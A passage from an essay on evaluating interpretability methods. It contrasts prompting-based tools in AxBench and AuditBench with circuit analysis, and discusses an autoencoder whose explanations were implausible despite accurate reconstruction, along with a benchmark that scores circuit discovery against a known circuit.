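Prompting steered models best in *AxBench*, and the best tools in *AuditBench* worked by prompting, but prompting doesn't explain what happens inside a network. A tool can also score well while its explanations are wrong. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The NLA began training with implausible descriptions of activations. It learned to reconstruct the activations almost as accurately as an ordinary NLA, but 99.3% of its statements were still implausible.

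Defenders of circuit analysis can reply that such contests favour quick methods and can't measure how complete an explanation is. A contest that scores only behaviour can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same behaviour, which is the case where Leo Gao expects circuits to matter most. The objection about speed is fair, since the agent in *AuditBench* had to stop after writing 25,000 tokens. It also had no tools that could trace a circuit, so the results don't show how well circuit analysis would have done.

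Researchers can measure completeness if they already know the circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to do the Mary and John task with a circuit they had specified, then checked how well each method identified its connections. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best method scored 0.81. Testing connections one at a time scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for a random ranking, even though it had produced one of the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small. Faithfulness may therefore be a poor guide to whether a method finds the right connections. But this circuit was also specified in advance, and it may differ from circuits that ordinary training produces.
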